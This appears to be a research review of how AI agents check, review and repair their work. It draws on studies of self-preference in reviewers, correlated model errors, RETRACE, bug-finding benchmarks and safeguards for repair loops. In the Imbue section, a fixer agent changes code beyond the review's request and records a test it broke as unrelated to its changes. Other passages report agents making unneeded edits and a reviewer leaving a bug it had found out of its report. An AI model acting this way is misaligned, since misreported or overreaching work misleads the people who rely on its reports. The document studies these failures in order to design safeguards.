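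The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated them for comparison, but a passage in the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater. Khullar and colleagues did find some leniency in all ten models they studied, though not in every setting.

Both the patch's position in the conversation and its authorship mattered. When a different model had written the patch, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the patch was presented in the conversation as the reviewer's own reply. A company that tests its reviewer only on other models' work could therefore miss the problem.

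Telling the reviewer who wrote the work made little difference by itself. In a related test on insecure patches, Khullar and colleagues used a fresh context and changed only the stated author, and the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other. Leaving out the words "you wrote this" therefore doesn't have the same effect as moving the work to a new conversation.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about a patch's security risk didn't consistently make it less lenient either. By contrast, the self-correction blind spot was small or absent in reasoning models. All these conversations were short, and the effect may differ after hundreds of tool calls.

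### A fresh reviewer can still be overconfident

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also used a reviewer in a fresh context. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files. One agent wrote a patch. A second agent running the same model received the task and the patch, explored the repository and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. It could read files and search the code but not run anything.

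In another version of the review, the second agent had to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate.

| Model | Patches that were correct | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, asked for bugs | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, asked for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
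| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their ordinary reviews barely separated correct patches from wrong ones. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were only 22 to 35 correct patches per model. The 95% interval for GPT's ordinary review is 0.46 to 0.70, and Claude's is 0.42 to 0.67, so neither is clearly better than guessing.

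Agents that made an estimate before any patch existed did at least as well, with AUROCs of 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. The differences are within the margin of error, but all of them favour the estimates made before the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts reviewers from what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The agent that had seen only the task put the chance of success at 45%, because it expected the exact name of an internal setting to be hard to find. The reviewer that saw the patch thought the logic looked sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

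Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence. Across the three models, the share of failing patches that received an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The average number of steps rose from 12.7 to 23.4, which raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. In one case, a patch added a book identifier to the list of fields that a search should fetch. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the surrounding code and gave the patch 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, correctly found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch 25%.

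For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates almost equally for correct patches (11 points) and wrong ones (12 points). A user could get the same effect by simply raising the pass mark. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for correct patches and 16 for wrong ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops for wrong patches suggest that the search found real faults, although the difference between correct and wrong patches is not statistically significant for either model.

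A fault-finding instruction can also require specific checks. Under the one in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the agent must first assume that its patch is wrong. It must then work out the correct result from the bug report before looking again at what the patch produces, and write a throwaway script to compare the two. It must also try empty, missing, extreme and malformed inputs. These steps give the reviewer something new to compare the work with, which a change of tone does not. A change of tone alone can do harm, and the "find problems" wording lowered GPT-4's score on quiz questions by almost nine points.

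The wording of the review instructions can also affect which findings reach the user. Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, describes a review in which GPT-5.5 identified a deadlock while reasoning but left it out of its report. Caridad attributes this to the built-in review instructions, which tell the model to limit what it reports. Asking for seven to ten comments recovered many of the missing bugs. This evidence comes from Greptile, which sells code review, so it is worth following up but not yet established.

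### Why the two experiments disagree

Khullar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, whereas Kaddour and colleagues measured 0.51 to 0.58. The choice of models is unlikely to explain the gap, since Kaddour and colleagues tested newer ones.

The patches probably explain much of it. Khullar and colleagues' models wrote their patches in one pass, so a wrong patch could contain mistakes that a single test run would have exposed. Kaddour and colleagues used patches from complete agent sessions of up to about 15 minutes, in which the agent could find and fix obvious faults. The remaining faults were those the agent's own checks had missed, as in Cuadron and Gupta's set of submitted code. By the rough conversion used above, an AUROC of 0.58 corresponds to a J of about 0.11, close to their best judge's 0.15.

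Some reviewers may also have recognised the right fix from their training data instead of working it out, because the SWE-bench issues and their official fixes were public before developers trained some of these models. Neither study tested this.

The results are compatible because the two studies asked different questions. Khullar and colleagues showed how much worse a reviewer judges its own work inside the conversation that produced it. Kaddour and colleagues showed how poorly a fresh reviewer may judge hard, finished work, but they didn't compare it with a review in the original conversation. Having a model rate the same finished patches in both settings would show how much the leniency matters in practice. Until then, using a fresh context is a sensible precaution, but a fresh reviewer's approval of a difficult patch is weak evidence that the patch is correct.

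### Preference for one's own answers

Using a different model as the reviewer would make sense if models favoured their own work even in a fresh context. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reported this preference and found it stronger in models better at recognising their own text. But a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated the two cases by using questions with known answers. A model had to choose between its own answer and another model's. On maths problems where exactly one of the two was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.57% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answer was seldom the wrong one. The second figure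 matters more for a reviewer, since the point of a review is to find the author's errors.

Even that 86% may have little to do with authorship. A model that gives a plausible wrong answer to a problem it can't solve may be just as likely to favour another model's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading questions, Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answer over a correct one with an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points higher than for another model's wrong answer.

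Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, including Chen and colleagues' study. On average, uncertainty about the question accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from an inability to judge hard questions, and a different reviewer would help only if it could answer those questions.

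This criticism doesn't apply to Khullar and colleagues' main comparison, because they had the model rate the same patch in different positions, so the difficulty was the same each time. It remains uncertain whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of this after adding their control.

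### Different models make many of the same mistakes

A second model can catch the first model's misconception only if it doesn't have the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. In the study, they picked the same one about 60% of the time.

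Suppose a reviewer answers each question itself and passes the author's work if the answers match. Suppose it also misses half of the questions the author missed. If their wrong answers to those questions matched only at the chance rate, the reviewer would pass about 17% of the author's wrong answers and catch 83%. If they matched 60% of the time, it would pass 30% and catch 70%.

Models from the same company shared slightly more errors, but accuracy mattered more. When either model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, agreement on errors was about 5.5 percentage points higher. Two strong models from competing companies can therefore share many errors, although a company would normally want a strong model as its reviewer.

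Models also make similar errors outside quiz questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Consulting all three was only marginally more informative than consulting one.

Some benefit from a different model does remain. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested pairs of authors and reviewers from a pool of 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured the *verifier gain*, which in this report's terms is:

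verifier gain = pass reliability − initial accuracy

For the 100 invoice lists, the gain is 77% − 60%, or 17 points. This is roughly the improvement from having the author try again until the reviewer accepts an answer. Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model reviewed itself.

That ranking is partly due to arithmetic. If a model is right 95% of the time, reviewing its own answers can raise their accuracy by at most five points, but reviewing a weaker model's answers can raise theirs by far more. The share of wrong answers that a reviewer accepts doesn't have this problem, and it shows the same pattern. More accurate models accepted a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share of those from other families.

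Lu and colleagues also suggest that a separate self-review adds little to models that already check while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

### Which of two models should review the other?

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. One model drafted a program. The reviewer then read the problem and the draft and returned a final program, without being able to run the code.

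| Author | Reviewer | Final programs correct | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 91.4% | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | $0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.7% | $0.44 |

Of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong drafts, Claude corrected 26 and GPT-5.5 itself corrected 21. Most of the improvement therefore came from a second attempt in a fresh context and didn't require a different model. GPT-5.5 corrected three of Claude's ten wrong drafts, the same number as Claude itself, but it also made 13 of Claude's correct drafts wrong.

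The simplest explanation is that Claude was better at these problems. Using Claude alone was also cheaper than any of the review arrangements. It was correct slightly more often than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer, and it cost about half as much. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of reviewing from that of solving the problem again, because the reviewer could write a new program.

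Greptile's comparison suggests that a different reviewer can help even when neither model is clearly stronger. Caridad had both models review 500 code changes written by Claude and 500 by OpenAI's Codex. Each found roughly 60–62% of the serious bugs in the other's changes, compared with 50–54% in its own. Each model also tended to miss the kinds of bugs it introduced most often. Greptile compiled the list of bugs itself and now sells a feature that sends each change to the other company's model, so someone without a commercial interest in the result should repeat the test.

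A small test by Kaddour and colleagues found no such benefit. When GPT and Gemini reviewed each other's patches, the AUROCs were 0.39 and 0.55, no better than the 0.55 and 0.57 when they reviewed their own. Each comparison used only 25 patches. Both reviewers scored GPT's patches higher than Gemini's. Overall, the evidence supports choosing a reviewer that is good at the task and, when two are about equally good, preferring a different model from the one that wrote the work.

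### Reconstructing the problem from the solution

Another way to make a reviewer more independent is to withhold some of the information. A reviewer that reads the request first tends to see the work as an answer to it and may overlook what is missing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, therefore hide the request during part of the review. Their system, RETRACE, uses the model that wrote the patch and works as follows:

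1. **Reconstruct the reasoning.** The model reads the bug report and the record of the agent's work, but not the patch. It states which evidence the agent relied on, how the argument runs and what change it should lead to.
2. **Reconstruct the problem.** The model reads the patch and a version of the record without the bug report or any restatement of it. It describes the problem that the patch appears to solve.
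3. **Compare.** The model checks the reconstructed problem against the real bug report, labels the match "same", "partial" or "different", and lists the gaps. It also checks whether the patch makes the change that the reasoning called for.
4. **Decide.** The agent submits the patch or revises it, using a plan that says whether the fault lies in the reasoning, the code or both.

In the invoice job, a reviewer that saw only the script and the letters might write: "This lists the unpaid June invoices in euros and drafts a reminder to every customer on the list." The request excludes customers with an open dispute, so comparing this description with the request would expose the goal error. It wouldn't expose the wrong exchange rate, because both would say only "in euros".

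Li and colleagues compared RETRACE with Self-Refine, in which the model can see the bug report while it reviews the patch. They tested both methods in two agent frameworks, using all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the first and 120 of them in the second.

| Framework and model | No added review | Self-Refine | RETRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 56.2% | 54.8% | 63.2% |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
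| OpenHands, GPT-5 mini | 37.5% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax M2.5 | 62.5% | 64.2% | 70.0% |

In the first framework, the ordinary review slightly lowered the score while RETRACE raised it, so extra effort alone doesn't explain the gain. In the third row, however, nearly all of the improvement came from reviewing the work at all, and RETRACE solved only four more tasks than Self-Refine.

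In a separate test on 120 tasks, the agent solved 60 without RETRACE, 68 with only the reconstructed reasoning, 68 with only the reconstructed problem and 73 with the full method. Hiding the bug report seems to help, but no more than making the agent's reasoning explicit. Li and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences of a few tasks may be due to chance. They also note that a vague bug report makes the comparison less useful, and that the reviewer may share the agent's weaknesses because it is the same model.

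### Searching for errors from scratch

The reviewers discussed so far judged one piece of work, usually a short one. Agents can also search a long document or a whole program for unreported errors. Results range from almost perfect to almost useless, depending on the material.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models find planted errors in economics papers that estimate the effects of a policy, such as a tax or a law. The benchmark is built on CRED, a codebook of the types of errors such papers can contain. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six of the errors, up from about 30% for the first reasoning models eighteen months earlier. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cheapest way to find half of the errors cost about 90 times less than a year before.

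The 99% detection rate applies to papers with a single planted error. Detection was worse when a paper contained several, and the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reader. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured the precision of the error reports with an older model, Codex 5.5, so there is no false-alarm rate to go with the 99%.

False alarms are hard to count in this kind of test, because a paper may contain real errors besides the planted ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and concluded that recall is now measurable but precision is not. Seven of the planted errors were not found by any system.

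Natural errors have proved harder to find. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested systems on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. Even with eight attempts per paper, the systems missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that didn't match any known one. This test predates the best CRED result, so newer models may do better.

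In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reviewed code changes. Its five most important findings covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before accepting a change and 64.2% of those they discovered only later. Performance fell by up to a quarter on one company's internal software, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines and more took knowledge of the business to find.

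*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the weakest results. It gave agents entire code repositories and told them to find and fix as many bugs as possible. The 100 repositories average 292,000 lines of code and contain 4,068 known bugs in total. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of seven models, fixed 4.7% of the bugs at an average cost of $72 per repository. Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3% at an average of $54 per repository.

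The scoring is strict. A repair counts only if the repository's original tests still pass, so one new fault can cancel every repair in that repository. Agents also get no credit for fixing real bugs that aren't on the list. But Lieret and colleagues kept only bugs that a reader could recognise from the repository itself, for example because the code contradicts the documentation. For 98% of the 50 bugs audited, at least three of four human reviewers agreed that a reader could do this.

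Repository size explains part of the gap between this result and CRED's. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 13.4% of the bugs in repositories with fewer than 100,000 lines and 1.2% in those with more than 500,000. More searching helped only a little, as ten runs of a cheaper model, each continuing from the last, raised its score from 1.6% to 3.5% on the five repositories with the most bugs. Reading the right file often wasn't enough either. After 140 actions, GPT-5.6 Sol had read 18.5% of the files that needed a repair but had fixed all the known bugs in only 1.7% of them.

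To find out what the agents lacked, Lieret and colleagues gave them hints on 20 of the repositories.

| What GPT-5.6 Sol knew about the bugs | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8% |
| Which files to change | 11.0% |
| Which lines to change | 19.2% |
| Which lines to change, with a separate run for each bug | 39.2% |
| The users' bug reports | 75.3% |
| The bug reports and the lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3% |

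Once it had the bug reports, the agent could fix most of the bugs, so repair was not the main difficulty. Knowing where the bugs were helped much less than knowing what was wrong, and even with the exact lines and a separate run for each bug, the agent fixed fewer than four in ten. A bug report describes what the program does and what somebody expected it to do, which the agent otherwise has to work out from the documentation, tests and surrounding code. In the invoice job, telling a reviewer that the euro amounts don't match the ledger would give it an error to explain, while pointing it to the line that converts dollars to euros would help little because the line looks normal.

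## Repairing what the review finds without breaking what was right

An agent that finds an error through its own checks often has less information than one that starts from a user's bug report. In Luo and colleagues' terminal study, agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected, ranging from 24% to 76% by model. Models that repaired more also had higher final accuracy (correlation 0.98).

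### Finding and fixing are separate abilities

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured the two abilities separately on 500 school maths problems. Each model reviewed its own wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected when asked to check | Corrected with the model's own guess at the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
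| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

GPT-3.5 recognised most of its errors but corrected only about a quarter. Claude 3 Haiku recognised very few but corrected slightly more than GPT-3.5, probably because it solved the problem again when asked to check. Both models did worse when they first guessed which step was faulty, perhaps because they often picked the wrong one. The paper says that these hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat went from five corrections to eight. Tyen and colleagues saw a clear gain when they gave models the true location of the error. All of these models are old, so the percentages matter less than the lack of any link between recognising errors and correcting them.

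A model may fail to fix an error even after it has been correctly flagged. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a detector flagged 178 wrong steps in maths solutions, and the model corrected at most 11.8% of them when prompted to look again. It left intact all 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged by mistake.

Newer coding agents repair far more bugs, but the agent that is best at locating bugs isn't necessarily the best at fixing them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave four agents 404 bugs that each needed changes in several places. Codex changed every file that the developers had changed in their own fix in 75% of cases, compared with 66% for Claude Code. Yet Claude Code fixed 93% of the bugs and Codex 87%. The comparison is rough because a valid fix can involve different files from the developers' fix.

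### From the error to a sound repair

After detecting an error, an agent has to find the cause, choose a change, apply it and check the result, including the parts that worked before.

If the agent gets the cause wrong, it may repair something that wasn't broken. In one example from *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026), a change to the database project Apache IoTDB broke one of its tests. Codex assumed the program's behaviour had changed and rewrote the part of the test that checks results. The fault was in the test's setup, which didn't match the program's new interface. When Codex also received the compiler error, the code change that caused it and the new interface, it repaired the setup and left the checks alone.

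Deciding how to repair existing work includes deciding whether to keep it. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five agents continue work that another agent had declared finished, although it failed hidden tests. The agents received the original request but no warning that the work was faulty. On one set of tasks, they succeeded in 13–34% of cases, compared with 51–72% when they started from scratch. No agent discarded the inherited code and started over.

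GPT-6-Sol named the defect and tried to repair it in 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers sampled, while three other agents did so in at most 2 of 30. Its repairs failed in all 11. These agents were continuing somebody else's work, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would gain by restarting its own, but it does make a fresh start worth trying after a failed repair.

Agents also tend to change more than they need to. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports unintended code changes in up to 59.33% of coding cases. Some changes do damage. In Nashid and colleagues' experiment, the two weaker of the four agents left programs failing an average of 1.5 and 2.1 more tests than before, although they could run the tests. More than 93% of their patches compiled, so a compiler would rarely have exposed the damage. Across all four agents, failed repairs used 33–440% more input tokens than successful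 ones.

### A review that made correct code worse

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse*, a company blog post from April 2026, describes an experiment with three agents. A writer produced a patch for a SWE-bench Pro task, a reviewer commented on it, and a fixer acted on the comments. The agents worked in separate environments and didn't share a conversation. In the cases the post describes, the writer ran on Claude Opus, the reviewer was either Claude Code Review or the open-source tool Vet, and the fixer ran on Opus or the weaker Claude Sonnet.

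The average score did not change significantly, and in more than 70% of trials the score stayed the same. Many of the review comments were still legitimate. In one program, a flag never changed to "true", so the program repeated its setup every time someone asked for its version. The fixer corrected this, but no test covered it. In another task, the review led every fixer, at every comment length, to make the one missing repair, which raised the score from 22 to 23 out of 23 tests.

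To study the harm, Imbue took 15 patches that already passed every test. Vet flagged eight of them, six for needing more tests and two for a real problem or a possible edge case. After the fixer addressed the comments, one patch no longer passed.

In one such failure that Imbue describes, Opus had correctly repaired the way a web browser reads colour values, and Vet's review called only for more tests. Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding, which broke an existing test. It recorded the test failure as unrelated to its changes and finished. Imbue uses the term *overreach* for cases where the fixer goes beyond what the review called for.

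Longer comments made overreach worse. In 64 trials on 16 tasks, Imbue compared full comments of over 6,000 characters with summaries of under 1,000.

| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

In one task, the reviewer reported a memory leak, a typo and some unused code. When Sonnet was given a summary of the review, it dealt with all three by changing four lines, and the patch still passed 16 of 17 tests. When it was given the full comments, it restructured eight files, and the patch passed only 8 of the 17 tests.

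The fixer's original instruction was to fix the issues identified. Imbue then tried softer versions, such as one that let the fixer skip any issue it wasn't confident about. These ended Sonnet's severe failures but made little difference to Opus. The exact wording hardly mattered as long as the fixer was allowed to skip issues. The experiment covered tasks from only two projects, so it is better evidence of how a review can do harm than of how often it does.

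### How many false alarms a repair loop can tolerate

Suppose an agent prepares 100 invoice lists, of which 90 are correct. The review detects six of the ten wrong lists, and the agent repairs three of those. The review then raises accuracy if the agent introduces errors into fewer than three correct lists. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how often a false alarm leads the agent to make a correct list wrong.

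| Correct lists spoiled per false alarm | False alarms at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 of the 90 correct lists |
| 1 in 8 | 24 of the 90 |
| 1 in 50 | Never, since 90 false alarms would spoil about two lists |

The middle row uses Imbue's result of one broken patch among eight that Vet flagged. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from under 1% to 53%. The last row uses Cuadron and Gupta's figure for random rejections. So a company that can't make its reviewer more accurate can still make the loop safe by making repairs less destructive.

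### When an agent recovers by itself

Agents also make and repair errors before they have a complete candidate solution, so anyone supervising them has to decide when to step in. The agents that Duan and colleagues studied recovered unaided from about half of their errors. They recognised at least 39% of all errors. This figure is a minimum because an agent can recognise an error and fail to fix it.

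Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in one collection of desktop and browser tasks and from 32.8% in another collection of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the first collection and three in the second, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. Recovery rates also differed between models. In the first collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%.

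When agents recovered from only some of their errors, they finished the task no more often than when they recovered from none. They completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. The higher rate after full recovery may be partly because those tasks were easier.

These results favour waiting a few steps after an error and intervening if it persists. Waiting would be a bad rule for irreversible actions, such as sending the reminders to customers. Duan and colleagues also built a predictor that uses the last five steps to estimate whether the agent will recover. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it identified 64% of the errors the agent would not resolve, and 28% of its warnings were unnecessary. They didn't test whether intervening on these warnings helps.

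### Training a model on its own candidates

Luo and colleagues tried to improve checking and repair through training. Usually, a weaker model (the student) learns to imitate complete runs by a stronger one (the teacher). It then sees how to check and repair the teacher's candidates, but in use it has to deal with its own, which may contain different errors. *Student-conditioned verification distillation* therefore has the student write the candidate:

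1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong.
2. The teacher takes over in the same environment, with the student's work so far and an instruction to check the candidate, repair any error and check again.
3. The researchers keep the run if its final result passes the official grader, and remove the added instruction.
4. The student learns to reproduce only the teacher's part of the run, with its own part as context.

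The students were three Qwen3.5 models and the teacher was GLM-5.2. Each student trained on about 7,500 runs. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained the same models on whole teacher runs, using the same tasks and number of examples.

| Benchmark and student | Before training | After copying whole runs | After learning from its own candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench2.1, 9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
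| TerminalBench2.1, 27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| TerminalBench2.1, 35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35B-A3B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

On the terminal tasks, the new method raised success rates by 9.74 to 16.85 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which the training tasks did not resemble, copying whole runs lowered every model's score. The new method lowered the smallest model's score by 2.2 points and raised the scores of the other two.

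With the new method, agents turned a correct candidate into a wrong result in fewer than 2% of runs. A little over half of the average gain came after the first candidate. The rest came from better first candidates, even though the students had trained only on the teacher's checks and repairs.

In a separate test on the smallest model, training worked best with the model's own candidates (33.3% success) and worst with the teacher's (29.2%). Each score is an average of only three runs, with a standard deviation of up to five points, so this is weak evidence that the source of the candidate matters. The result fits Wu and colleagues' finding that training on planted errors fails to teach models to correct their own errors.

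Luo and colleagues compared turns and token use on tasks that all three versions of a model had solved. Models trained with the new method took 12.0–35.6% fewer turns than the untrained versions and used 0.3–22.4% fewer tokens in total. But they wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as many output tokens, which providers usually charge more for than input, so a run could still cost more. Models trained to copy whole runs took slightly fewer turns than those trained with the new method.

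### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can keep the earlier version of its work, which is the simplest protection against a bad repair. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had a small model revise 30 faulty functions three times, even when a function was already correct. With current test results in the prompt, 82.0% of the programs were correct after the first revision and 67.3% after the second.

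In a later experiment, the software accepted a change only if it passed a further set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. In 135 runs that started from correct code, the ordinary loop broke 13 programs and the protected one broke none. In 135 runs that started from wrong code, the protection reduced successful repairs from 100 to 93. At these rates, the protection is worthwhile if more than 35% of the work is initially correct. All 13 breakages came from three tasks, so the benefit on other tasks is uncertain.

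Another safeguard is to require a failing case before any change. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports for code that already contained the fix. The agents made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases, and more reasoning had no significant effect.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
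|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug; if it is absent, report that and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

With the second instruction, Sonnet realised in 79.5% of runs that the bug was gone, but it often edited the code anyway. It needed explicit permission to do nothing. The third instruction gave that permission, but it also made both models more likely to leave an incorrect or partial fix unchanged. Sonnet's rate of this error rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, and GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. An agent should therefore try to reproduce every part of the reported problem before concluding that nothing is wrong.

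After a change, the agent should rerun the old checks as well as the new one. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), Codex followed outdated project instructions and rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs. The original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when the researchers restored them. It is safest to run unaltered copies of the tests before and after the repair, and to treat any new failure as damage until the agent can show otherwise. Sonnet couldn't have dismissed the failed colour test under that rule.

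The results also have to come from the current version of the program. Gao and colleagues gave a model correct programs together with failure reports from earlier, faulty versions. The model broke 34 of 135 programs, compared with 4 of 135 when the reports were current. In one case, a smaller model received a repaired cipher that shifted letters by 4 places, along with an old report from a version that shifted them by 12. The smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs.

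A limit on the number of rounds prevents an agent from undoing its own repairs indefinitely. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had two small models repeatedly look for bugs in the same programs, without tests or any record of earlier changes. In one setting that started from correct programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke 29.3% of the correct versions it reviewed and repaired only 6.2% of the wrong ones. Some runs ended in a cycle of making and reversing the same changes. Software that saves each version can detect such a cycle by looking for an exact repeat.

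No single limit on repair attempts is right for every job. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved one problem only at the third repair, while several problems were not solved by any model even after four. A low limit will lose some late successes, but it avoids long series of repairs that fail.

When the agent reaches the limit or repeats a change, it should hand the job to a person, along with the last good version, the failing case and the repairs it has tried. Imbue recommends something similar for issues the fixer skips, though its experiment didn't measure how well people then resolve them. Repeated repairs may mean the agent lacks a fact. If it keeps changing the euro amounts and they still don't match the ledger, someone in finance can tell it which exchange rate to use.

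## How much review to buy, and in what order

Asking finance for the exchange rate takes a few minutes of somebody's time. The demands of another round of self-review can be easier to overlook. It uses tokens, costs money, adds waiting time, fills up the model's context, and raises false alarms that take up people's attention.

### What a review costs

*FlowPlan* (2026) points out that every call to the model sends the whole conversation so far, so a check late in a long job reprocesses everything before it. Suppose the conversation has reached 50,000 tokens and each check takes one call and adds 2,000 more. Ten checks process about 590,000 input tokens to produce 20,000 new ones. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text but not the number of tokens processed. The checks also take up context that the agent may need for the rest of the job.

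*Tokenomics* (2026) found that token use in ChatDev, a system in which several agents develop software together, was concentrated in code review and consisted mostly of input. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 465 changes written by agents, found that reviewing agents used more tokens on poorly maintained code without writing more comments.

Checking work with fixed rules takes far less time and money than asking a model to judge it. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a coded check takes microseconds, while a model's judgement takes seconds and uses tokens. *HALLMARK* (2026) found that checking citations with a model costs about 100 times as much as using rule-based tools, and that agents cost another two to five times as much without a proportional gain. Rules can also limit what a model has to read. The review system *OpenCodeReview*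 (2026) uses fixed rules to decide which files go to the model. In its developers' own comparison, it scored better than Claude Code and used 5 to 15 times fewer tokens.

Human attention is often the most expensive part of review. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper that favours replacing human reviewers, puts code review at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. As the work being reviewed improves, false alarms take up a larger share of that time. When 40 of 100 invoice lists were wrong, the review described earlier raised 24 true alarms and 6 false ones. If only 5 were wrong, the same rates would give 3 true alarms and 9 or 10 false ones.

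### Diminishing returns

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, which compared instructions to verify, also tested interventions at the point where an agent tries to finish. In some, the software rejected the agent's first attempt and told it to keep working. In others, a cheaper model in a fresh context inspected the work, ran its own checks and reported back. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over seven coding models.

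| Who checks at the end | Gain on terminal tasks | Cost | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent, after a rejection | 2.1–6.0 points | 1.60–1.76× | 4.1–6.2 points | 1.48–1.56× |
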